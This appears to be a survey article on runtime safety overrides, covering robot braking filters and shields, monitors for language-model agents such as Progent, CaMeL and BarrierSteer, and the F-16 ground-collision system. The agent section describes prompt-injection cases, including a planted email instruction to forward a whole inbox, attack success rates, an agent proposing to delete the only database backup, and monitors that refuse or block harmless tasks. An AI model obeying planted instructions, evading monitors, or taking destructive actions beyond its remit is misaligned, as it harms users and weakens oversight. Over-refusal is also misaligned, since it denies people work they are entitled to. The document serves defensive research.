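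In simulation, the researchers ran 100 attempts at each of three tasks while a ball moved around the table. The arm succeeded in 70% of attempts without an override, 69% with path braking that allowed no contact, and 4% with a barrier filter. Controlling the arm through its joint angles instead of the position of its hand had already reduced the success rate from 91% to 70%, which accounts for most of the loss with path braking.

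A real arm then had to sort blocks beside a person, take blocks from a moving hand, and put food into the mouth of a printed face, with 30 attempts in each setting. Success averaged 79% without the override and 80% with it. On the sorting task, the barrier filter succeeded in only 43% of attempts, compared with 80% for path braking. Each check took 0.20 milliseconds to compute with path braking and 0.64 with the barrier filter.

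With path braking, there were no safety violations. Without it, every attempt included at least one, and the arm was in violation 56% of the time. A violation means that the arm was moving too forcefully in a place the person could have reached, not necessarily that it hit anyone. Path braking suits obstacles that move away. If somebody leaves a box in the arm's path, the arm stops and waits until the network chooses another path.

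### Learning to rely on the override

The networks in these robot experiments learned their tasks before the researchers added an override. Training with the override running can prevent damage while the network is still making mistakes. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program learned to cross a grid without slipping into lava. Without the override, which the paper calls a shield, the program eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. With the shield, it earned a high reward early and fell in only a few times.

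However, a network that trains behind an override may never learn to be safe without it. If the car's filter brakes fully whenever the lorry is 25 m away, the network earns the same reward whether it proposes to hold speed or to brake. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep their shield running after training.

What the network learns also depends on how the training program records an override. If the program records the braking as the network's own choice, the network learns what braking leads to but not that holding speed is dangerous. If it records the proposal to hold speed together with the safe result, the network learns to treat holding speed as harmless. The program can also penalise the proposal, which teaches the network to avoid it.

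Phan and colleagues compared two of these methods, learning from the replacement commands and receiving penalties, on a simulated pendulum. They trained networks for a million steps, then tested them without an override. The networks that had learned from the replacement commands gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, on average within about the first 15 of 500 steps. The networks that had received penalties completed all 1,000 runs safely. The result was the same with two learning algorithms and when the replacement was a random safe command. But the penalty method also ended a training run whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable command, so the experiment did not test the penalty by itself.

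Researchers also study reliance on an override through ablation, which means removing one part of a system to find out what it contributes. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) is an early example that focuses on overrides. The ablation in *Learning When to Act* (2026) suggests that relying on an override can be useful, because networks can wait longer between commands when an override catches their mistakes. The networks chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, aiming to send as few commands as possible. Removing the override and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a quadcopter.

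In the same work, the researchers fixed the waiting time for the pendulum and let the network learn only the commands. The override then acted on 80.6% of steps. A success rate alone would not reveal how heavily the controller relied on the override.

One way to reduce this reliance is to train the network to predict the filter's corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a training term that pulls each proposal towards the command the filter would have allowed. This is meant to make overrides rarer and smaller.

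### The separation theorem

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training behind a filter need not limit how good a network can become, though many researchers assumed it did. Their theorem requires the perfect filter that Hsu and colleagues described, which changes only unsafe commands, meaning those that could take the machine out of the largest recoverable set.

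For a state *s* and a command *a*, let φ(*s*, *a*) be the command that the filter lets through. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the highest total reward the machine can expect after carrying out *a*, if it stays safe from then on. The main step of the proof is that

max over all *a* of *Q*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) = max over safe *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The two sides are equal because a perfect filter can output every safe command and no unsafe ones. A network that learns behind the filter, without any information about safety, therefore has the same options as one that searches directly for the best safe behaviour. Oh and colleagues also show that any algorithm that would eventually find the best behaviour in an ordinary problem of this kind will still find it behind the filter, and that the machine stays safe during training.

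The theorem assumes that training starts in the recoverable set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the filter nor the environment changes. The filter must also stay on after training, because a controller can get a perfect score while commanding acceleration towards the lorry if the filter always turns that command into braking. The theorem therefore does not contradict the pendulum results of Phan and colleagues, who removed the override before testing.

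A filter that is too cautious limits performance. If the car's filter always allows for a wet road, no amount of training will let the network use the extra 25 m that a dry road offers at 20 m/s. The theorem also does not cover a filter that changes during training. *RECREG* (2026) describes such a filter, based on an estimate of the safe set that improves during training. The paper argues that treating overrides as part of the environment does not solve the learning problem, and it changes the learning rule instead.

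Nobody can compute a perfect filter for a robot with dozens of sensor readings, so Oh and colleagues tested approximate ones. In one task, a simulated two-wheeled car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to drive round a circle as fast as possible between walls. One filter simulated each proposed command followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and approved the command only if the car could come to a stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. Another filter used a network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods.

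Networks trained with either filter scored at least as well as those trained without one. On the circle, the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because without it, driving faster there leads to many crashes from which the network learns little.

The zero violations cover only the period when the network was learning the task, which lasted 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. Before that, the researchers had trained the fallback for two million steps in simulation, where crashes do no damage. A team without a good simulator would need another way to get a fallback.

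### Robots that play against each other

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can do better by changing strategy in the filtered game, neither could do better with any other safe strategy in the original game. The proof does not cover an opponent willing to break the rules.

The experiments tested the method with four-legged robots on a field 5.2 m long. In the even game, each robot tried to reach the other's end first. In the other game, one robot attacked and the other defended. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The table compares a network trained behind a learned filter with networks trained in two other ways, each playing with and without that filter. The win and safety rates are percentages of 31,200 simulated games.

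| Training | Filter during play | Even game: won | Even game: safe | Attack and defence: won | Attack and defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | Yes | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Game ends at a violation | No | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Game ends at a violation | Yes | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Penalty for violations | No | 52.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| Penalty for violations | Yes | 53.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 76.6 |

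In the even game, the filter made both networks safer but hardly changed how often they won, although it should have won them some games by itself, since a violation loses the game. The filter did more harm in the attack-and-defence game, where the network whose training games had ended at a violation won 22 percentage points fewer games with it and was no safer.

Wu and colleagues explain that these networks kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter kept interrupting them. A network trained behind the filter is interrupted during training and learns tactics that avoid needless interruptions. The win rates fit this explanation, but a count of interruptions would be more direct evidence.

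The robots that trained with the filter still broke a rule in at least a tenth of games. On real hardware, against a person, the filtered robot scored in 7 of 10 attacks and won 7 of 10 defences. It stayed safe in 8 of the attacks and 9 of the defences. The best unfiltered network scored in 5 attacks and won 6 defences, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another network stayed safe in all ten defences but lost every one, because it walked across the field without challenging the attacker.

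### Blending instead of switching

Hard switching can also slow down learning. When many different proposals all lead to the same fallback command, the network gets little information about which of them was closest to being safe. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, whose authors include Lui Sha, replace the switch with a weighted average. The machine carries out

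(1 − λ) × the network's command + λ × the fallback's command.

The weight λ depends on a safety margin *m*, which is 1 well inside the recoverable set and 0 at its edge:

λ = (e^(*p*(1 − *m*)) − 1)/(e^*p* − 1).

The number *p* sets how late the fallback takes effect, and the network learns it during training. With half the margin left, the fallback's weight is 27% if *p* = 2 and 2% if *p* = 8. With a tenth left, the weights are 79% and 45%, respectively. The network's random experiments shrink as λ rises, so it explores less near the edge.

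Averaging two controllers' commands is unsafe in general, as seen with the car. Cao and colleagues therefore keep a hard limit at which the fallback takes full control. This limit provides the safety guarantee, while the blending is meant to help the network learn. They compared the methods in four simulations, with five training runs each. Each table cell gives the average score (higher is better), followed by the average number of violations.

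| Task | No override | Hard switch | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 478.6; 74.4 | 384.5; 0 | 477.7; 0 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −155.0; 24.4 | −124.0; 0 | −131.2; 0 |
| Flying a quadcopter to a goal | 0.6; 2,437.2 | 17.5; 50.0 | 740.8; 0 |
| Walking on rough ground | 601.5; 1,895.6 | 1,880.5; 0.2 | 2,015.2; 0 |

Blending made by far the most difference on the quadcopter. The hard switch did slightly better on glucose, and the walking scores varied too much between runs to show which method was better.

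Another experiment tested the effect of giving the fallback and the task different aims. The fallback always brought the cart back to the centre, while the network had to hold it 0, 10 or 20 cm away. With the hard switch, overrides became rarer at first, but for the 10 and 20 cm targets they stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and the network's estimates of future reward became much less accurate. With blending, the fallback's weight kept falling. The researchers also trained a network in three runs on a real cart and pole, at 50 commands a second. It improved without leaving the safe region and relied less on the fallback as it learned.

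### Slow machines and good sensors

Most of the faults in these experiments were bad commands, such as reversed steering or doubled speed. A Simplex proof already covers any command, so these tests mainly check whether engineers built the system correctly. Faults that break one of the proof's assumptions, such as the wheel slip on the delivery robot, are more informative. None of these experiments tested the monitor with a lidar that overestimated distances by 2 m or on a robot with worn-out brakes.

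The monitors also had unusually good information. Many of the simulations gave them the machine's exact state, and in the games against a person, both the robot and the person wore tracking devices. A car has to detect pedestrians who wear no trackers, sometimes in rain or behind parked vehicles.

Small robots also have more room for error. Phan and colleagues' simulated rover could stop from full speed in 0.2 m and detect obstacles 2 m away, ten times its stopping distance. To have the same ratio, a car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road would need to detect every obstacle from 250 m away.

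## Tests on language-model agents and other systems without a physical model

The car's braking rule uses an equation for stopping distance, but many decisions have no such equation. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a language model that manages a company's database and needs to free disk space. It finds a backup folder called "active", takes the name to mean that a backup is in progress, and proposes to delete the contents. The command is valid and the model has permission to run it, but the folder holds the only copies that could be used to restore the database.

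Designers have to mark the forbidden states before they can compute a recoverable set, but there is no agreed list of the states that count as "a mistaken change to a server" or "harmful text". The monitor can apply exact rules to anything with a definite form, such as the name of a command or the address on an email. For everything else, it needs a learned judgement, usually from another neural network.

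### Checking each tool call

A language-model *agent* acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, such as an email client, with particular inputs. A fixed program can check each call before it runs. This guards against the agent's own mistakes and against *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

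*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a list of permitted tool calls. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice, and at first the list allows only a search for that email. Alice wants the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the list grows to allow reading email and posting to Slack. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to do this, Progent blocks the call because no rule permits sending email, and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary.

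A language model writes the list of permitted calls and proposes changes to it as the agent learns more. Before a change takes effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions) checks whether the new list would allow any call the old one did not. If it would, the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can never grow without approval. The theorem does not cover whether the first list was right or the approvals were wise.

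The design was tested on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Attacks on an agent running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many of its users' tasks with protection as without. But in this test the system automatically approved every expansion of the list, so the theorem put no limit on what the list could contain. The result is evidence that the language model wrote good lists. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes to the list were expansions, so reviewing them added little work.

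In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) write rules that each combine an event, a condition and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour water, the program stops it unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, so it can water a houseplant but not a laptop. Without such rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With them, it completed none in any of ten categories, and its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

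The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result is little evidence of how the rules would handle hazards that nobody listed. The researchers also gave a programming agent deliberately risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run, but the researchers inspected those 333 and judged 58 of them harmless. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, after seeing a tenth of the cases, its rules caught 87% of the risky code.

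### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A rule about a single call cannot express "refund the person who sent me money last week", because the recipient is unknown until the agent looks up the transactions. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design from Google, therefore uses rules about sequences of calls. The agent must first list the transactions, and may then send money only if the recipient is listed as a sender in last week's records and the amount also appears there. Like a shield, Sapien tracks progress with an automaton, but it has no model of the environment, so it cannot work out where a permitted call could lead.

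Tiffany and colleagues also ran an unusually strict security test. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the rules permitted any sequence of tool calls that achieved the attacker's aim. The rules excluded 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks. On Toolathlon, a plain list of permitted tools excluded about half as many. Agents bound by the rules completed nearly as many tasks as unconstrained ones, within a few percent.

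Where the information in a call comes from can matter as much as the order of the calls. The same email may be a routine report or a leak, depending on which files its text came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore proposes a monitor that records which messages, approvals and earlier results influenced each action.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts whatever the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

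Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in some chat messages and tell him that a meeting is at three. The program reads the messages, uses the second model to extract the address, and sends the note. An instruction hidden in the messages can't add a step to the program, though it could make the second model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and a rule can block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source. That rule would also block the task when there is no attack, because Bob's real address comes from the same messages.

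*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines *control-flow integrity*, the property that CaMeL enforces, as keeping the agent's actions within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot create a branch.

The property holds for a single agent, but if one agent pastes text from a database into its instructions to another, the second agent treats that text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a group of agents can therefore lose the property even when each agent has it, and they restore it by sending data through a separate channel. Across five models, attacks on groups of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channel. The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5,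 followed planted instructions in at most 1.5% of cases even without CaMeL, so the defenses had little room to lower their rates in this test.

### Harmless tasks that the rules block

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as keeping "comparable task performance", but later tests showed larger losses. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with no attacks, CaMeL and their own extension of it each blocked 17. On a set of professional tasks for groups of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. These losses occur partly because the planning model has to write its whole program without having seen the data.

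How much a monitor reduces task completion depends heavily on how much its rules permit. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for customer-service agents and proved that it allows a tool call only if the call satisfies a formal policy. The monitor looks up facts in the company's records, so an agent cannot pass a check by asserting that the customer has agreed. The guarantee holds only if those records are accurate and every call goes through the monitor. The monitor reduced the number of calls that broke the policy and changed a record from at least 33 to none, and the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9%.

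In another test, the same monitor let agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the one field where the harmless tasks required no changes, the success rate on those tasks stayed the same.

Blocking a call can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a few simple checks raised the success rate in some cases, because the blocked calls would have corrupted a record beyond repair.

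Formal rules also miss some breaches. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules covering only the parts of the written customer-service policies that a program could check. A language model acting as judge found breaches of the full policies in 9.7% of unmonitored conversations and 6.5% of monitored ones. The judge makes mistakes, but some breaches are bound to remain because no exact rule can decide questions such as whether an email is a faithful summary of a document. Sapien uses a language model for questions like that.

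### Letting the monitor decline to decide

A learned monitor usually produces a score, such as the estimated probability *p* that an email is harmful. Suppose the loss is 100 for sending a harmful email, 1 for blocking a harmless one, and 0.5 for asking a person. The expected loss is then 100*p* for sending the email and 1 − *p* for blocking it. Sending has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 0.5%, and blocking has the lowest when *p* is above 50%. In between, the monitor should ask a person.

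Statisticians call this third choice the *reject option*. C. K. Chow analysed it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. It helps only if the loss from asking is small enough. In this example, if that loss were more than 0.99, the monitor would do better to send or block every email itself. The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If the monitor estimates a 0.1% chance of harm for each email in a group of which 5% are harmful, it sends them all without asking.

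*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold without assuming that the scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose the designers collect 999 harmful emails that they did not use to train the monitor, and score each one. They set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score and flag every email that scores at or above it. If the next harmful email comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions among theirs. The monitor misses the email only if its score falls in the lowest ten positions, so the chance of a miss is at most 1%, however poor the monitor is.

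This guarantee does not limit false alarms, so if a poor monitor gives harmful and harmless emails similar scores, the threshold will flag nearly every email. The 1% is also an average over the sets of examples that the designers might have collected. For a particular set of 999, the true rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With fewer than 99 examples, the only way to guarantee 1% is to flag every email.

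The crucial assumption is that future cases resemble the collected ones. Statisticians call the exact condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probabilities. This condition can fail when a company launches a new product or its customers start writing in another language. It also fails when people adapt to the filter, so no text filter is guaranteed to catch everything.

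### When harm is rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harm is rare enough. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 99% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. In a million outputs, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 337 hours to review them all. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more harmful outputs.

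A second monitor could check only the flagged outputs. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, with 2 misses in total. But two networks that learned from similar text are likely to share mistakes, as independently written programs do. A language model is also much slower than a fixed rule, which takes microseconds. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that one design, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before every change to a record, lengthened simulated airline conversations by 74%.

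### Learned barriers inside a language model

A monitor can also act before a language model writes its text. For each word or part of a word, the model computes a long list of numbers called its *hidden state*. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a method that treats this list as the state of a machine and applies the barrier functions that engineers use for robots.

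The method records the hidden states behind safe and unsafe responses, then trains small networks to give a value *b* that is at least zero for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The training data are rough, because every state in an unsafe response counts as unsafe, even if only one sentence was harmful. When *b* becomes negative while the language model is writing, the method makes the smallest change to the hidden state that moves *b* back towards zero at a required rate, which is α times how far *b* is below zero. α corresponds to γ in the car's barrier function, but here a larger value means a stronger correction, because the language model is already outside the learned safe set when the method acts.

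The table gives results, in percent, for four small models with and without the method. The fixed attacks used methods that the researchers had also used to produce training data, but were meant to elicit kinds of harm that the data did not include. The adaptive attack was tuned to each protected model.

| Model | Fixed attacks that worked | Adaptive attacks that worked | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
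|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The method stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but more than half of the adaptive ones still worked on Gemma, where the result varied widely between training runs. Tran and colleagues' claim that the method preserves the models' usefulness holds for three of the models, but Qwen2 solved only about half as many maths problems as before. With α a hundred times larger, the adaptive attack worked on Qwen2 only 3% of the time, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

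Barriers trained separately for each of 14 kinds of harm can also be combined. Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test requests without a barrier, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14. A correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per word or part of a word, compared with at least 140 milliseconds for the closest earlier method.

Tran and colleagues prove that each correction moves the hidden state towards the learned safe set if the state changes roughly as their simple equation assumes. They acknowledge that this protects the reader only if the learned barrier matches what people mean by harmful. Damare and colleagues could verify their learned barriers for physical machines because they knew which states were forbidden. Nobody can list the hidden states that lead to harmful text, so the evidence for Tran and colleagues' barrier comes from testing.

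### Refusing, asking and undoing

The car's fallback ends with the car parked. The simplest equivalent for an agent is to refuse, but doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent's job is to disconnect an infected computer from a network, a planted instruction to stop work does harm even though the agent makes no forbidden call. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien does not protect against this.

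Nikolaou and colleagues check a CaMeL plan before any of it runs. Because the plan is a program, they can turn it into an automaton and test every path through it, for example to see whether each one reaches a required step. In a simulated security office, their check rejected all seven unsafe plans, such as one that never disconnected the computer and one that opened an incident report without resolving it. A simplified CaMeL rejected one of the seven, but the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express.

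A refusal hinders an agent less if the agent can try again. When Sankar and colleagues told their agents which rule a call had broken and how to fix the call, four of the five models completed more tasks than after a bare refusal. They also wrote a program that searches for a permitted call close to the forbidden one, much as a safety filter does for a robot. If an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70, the program can suggest 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. The program found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 calls whose only fault was a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. So far they have run it only on recorded calls, not while an agent was running.

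Asking a person adds knowledge that the monitor lacks, but it takes time. He and Yu assume, without measuring it, a typical wait of 12 minutes for an on-call engineer. They also warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve requests carelessly, so the false alarms in the earlier calculation are dangerous as well as expensive.

Undoing an action works only if the action is reversible and somebody notices the problem in time. An operator can restore a server's old settings within seconds, but cannot restore a database after deleting its only backup.

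### Proposals for cloud servers and telecom networks

He and Yu propose to protect cloud servers with a panel of language models. An agent submits a proposed change with its evidence. A program estimates the risk and picks two, four or seven reviewing models, which come from different developers and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. The models vote, and reviewers in critical roles can veto the change. A separate gate, not the reviewers, changes the servers, and only after checking the signatures on the votes.

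The proof shows that if the gate works as designed and its keys are secure, no change can go through without valid votes from the correct panel. Whether the votes are right has to be tested. He and Yu built a prototype and tested it on invented changes to servers, databases and access rights.

| Monitor | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
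| The proposing model checks itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel typically took between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds. The panel of copies did no better than a single model, which fits the concern that copies share mistakes. However, the copies were of a small model, so comparing the two panels does not isolate the effect of diversity. In a simulation where the mixed panel's members always failed together, the panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

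These figures come from scenarios that the researchers generated from templates and labelled themselves. About a third of the test changes were unsafe. If only 1 in 1,000 were, the same panel would reject about 31 safe changes for each unsafe one it stopped. Nobody has yet reported how the panel performs on a working cloud service.

A further problem in telecom networks is that several learned controllers may act on the same equipment. One might raise a radio mast's power to carry more traffic while another lowers it to save energy, and each decision would pass a check on its own. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) notes that current methods for open radio networks mostly use fixed rules to suppress one of the conflicting actions or to restore the old settings after performance has dropped.

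Belter and Głąbowski propose storing each decision with the assumptions it depends on, such as the load on a particular link. If another controller changes that load, the monitor would recheck the earlier decision. This would help with approvals that were right when given but have since become outdated. They offer an initial design and a formal model, and leave experiments to future work.

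## Records of overrides in service

Most overrides with long service records overrule a person or a fixed program, not a learned predictor. The F-16's ground-collision system takes control from a pilot, automatic emergency braking takes it from a driver, and some insulin pumps interrupt a dosing schedule. Companies have put overrides around neural networks in cars and data centres, but have published much less about how those overrides perform.

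### The F-16's automatic pull-up

A fighter pilot in a hard turn can black out within seconds as blood drains from the brain. Pilots can also become disoriented in cloud, or concentrate on a target and lose track of the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, crashes like these, with nothing wrong with the aircraft, account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes, and it entered service in late 2014.

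In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who blacked out in a turn at more than 8 g, or eight times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over three miles up to under 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. With less than four seconds left, the jet rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

The software works out the aircraft's position from GPS and its other instruments, and compares the predicted path with a stored map of terrain heights. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, explain that such systems usually predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. Comparing that path with the terrain tests whether the aircraft is still in the recoverable set. When the predicted recovery would clear the ground by no more than a fixed buffer, the system rolls the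 wings level and pulls up. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

Shapiro describes two requirements that rank above preventing collisions. "Do no harm" means that the system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. "Do not interfere" means that pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation. Taken literally, this ranking rules out a pull-up that would break the wings, even if no gentler maneuver would clear the ground.

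Altunkaya and Ozkol also count the pilot's ability to intervene as part of doing no harm. If the terrain map or the calculated position is wrong, the pilot may be the only one who can tell.

### Why it waits

Older ground collision avoidance systems only warned the pilot. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified unnecessary warnings as the main weakness of these systems, because pilots soon learned to ignore them. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react. In a 45° dive at 550 knots, an F-16 loses about 650 feet every second, so allowing two seconds to react means warning the pilot 1,300 feet higher. A pilot making a deliberate low pass would therefore hear many unnecessary warnings.

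An automatic system can wait longer, and the harder it can pull, the longer it can wait. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) estimates that, in the same dive, a 7 g pull started at once would have used about 2,000 feet of altitude, and a 4 g pull 3,500 to 4,000 feet. A system limited to 4 g would therefore have to act two or three seconds sooner than one that could pull 7 g, and would override more pilots who were about to recover by themselves.

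Altunkaya and Ozkol call a recovery nuisance-free if its lowest point just touches the buffer above the ground and at least one control command is at its maximum until that point. A gentle pull-up counts as a nuisance because the pilot could have pulled up later and harder.

A barrier function normally spreads a correction over time, so in a dive it would start to raise the nose early. Altunkaya and Ozkol adjust theirs for pitch, bank and speed so that it waits and then acts at full strength, which is the opposite of what passengers in a car want. A second filter checks that the pull-up stays within the aircraft's limits. The design prevented a crash in 499 of 500 simulated dives from random starting points.

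*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on training, on having no nuisance activations, and on recovery manoeuvres that resembled those a pilot would choose. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in 103 test flights, which ended in 2010. If those pull-ups were independent, the true failure rate under the test conditions was below 0.18% at 95% confidence.

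### Counting the saves

Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave the latest public count of pilots and aircraft saved by the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that she announced a contract on 2 December to install the system on Israeli F-16s and said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s.

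Some earlier counts are inconsistent with this one. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* reports 11 pilots saved, the latest in July 2020. Marine Corps Times' *Could a fighter jet software upgrade have saved this pilot's life* (2024) reports 16.

| Date of count | Source | Pilots | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Shapiro | 4 | 4 |
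| 2019 | Altunkaya and Ozkol | 8 | 7 |
| 2020 | Air Force Research Laboratory | 11 | 10 |
| 2024 | Marine Corps Times | 16 | Not given |
| December 2026 | NEWSru.co.il | At least 13 | 12 |

The figure of 16 may include other aircraft, since Marine Corps Times mentions the F-22 as well as the F-16. Galaor's figure may also be old, since it matches the one on a Lockheed Martin web page that still describes installations in 2019 and 2020 as future plans.

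Somebody also has to decide what counts as a save. The instructor in Shapiro's account learned only from the cockpit recording whether the system or the student had pulled the jet up. In a recovery shown in a Lockheed Martin video, a student regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder. Because the system acts so late, most of these aircraft would probably have crashed without it. But a pilot who can pull 7 g could start a little later than a system that pulls 5 g, so a few pilots might have recovered without it.

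A list of saves has no control group, so to measure how many crashes the system prevented, the Air Force would need crash rates for similar flying with and without it. The case for installing the system did use rates. Development had stopped in the 1990s, and in 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data behind that decision and found that the study had counted accidents without dividing by flying hours. After including the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who were incapacitated or reacted too slowly.

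The Air Force then predicted that the system would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life. The number of saves has already passed 10, but it is impossible to tell from the count alone whether the system has done better than expected or some of the pilots counted as saved would have survived without it.

Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, goes further, saying that the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that first received it. Crash records could test this. If a fleet normally lost one aircraft a year this way, it would have a 37% chance of a year without a loss even if the override did nothing, but less than a 1% chance of five loss-free years in a row. Other changes could still explain part of any drop in crashes. Billie Flynn, a former test pilot, told Marine Corps Times that better training and better-fitting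 pressure suits had made blackouts rarer.

The US Navy's Super Hornets do not have Auto GCAS, but they make a poor control group because there are too few recorded blackout deaths to estimate a rate. Lieutenant Richard Bullock died in a Super Hornet in June 2022 after he apparently blacked out, and Flynn is certain that Auto GCAS would have saved him. The Navy said in 2024 that it had recorded no other injury or death from a blackout in five years.

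### Crashes it did not prevent

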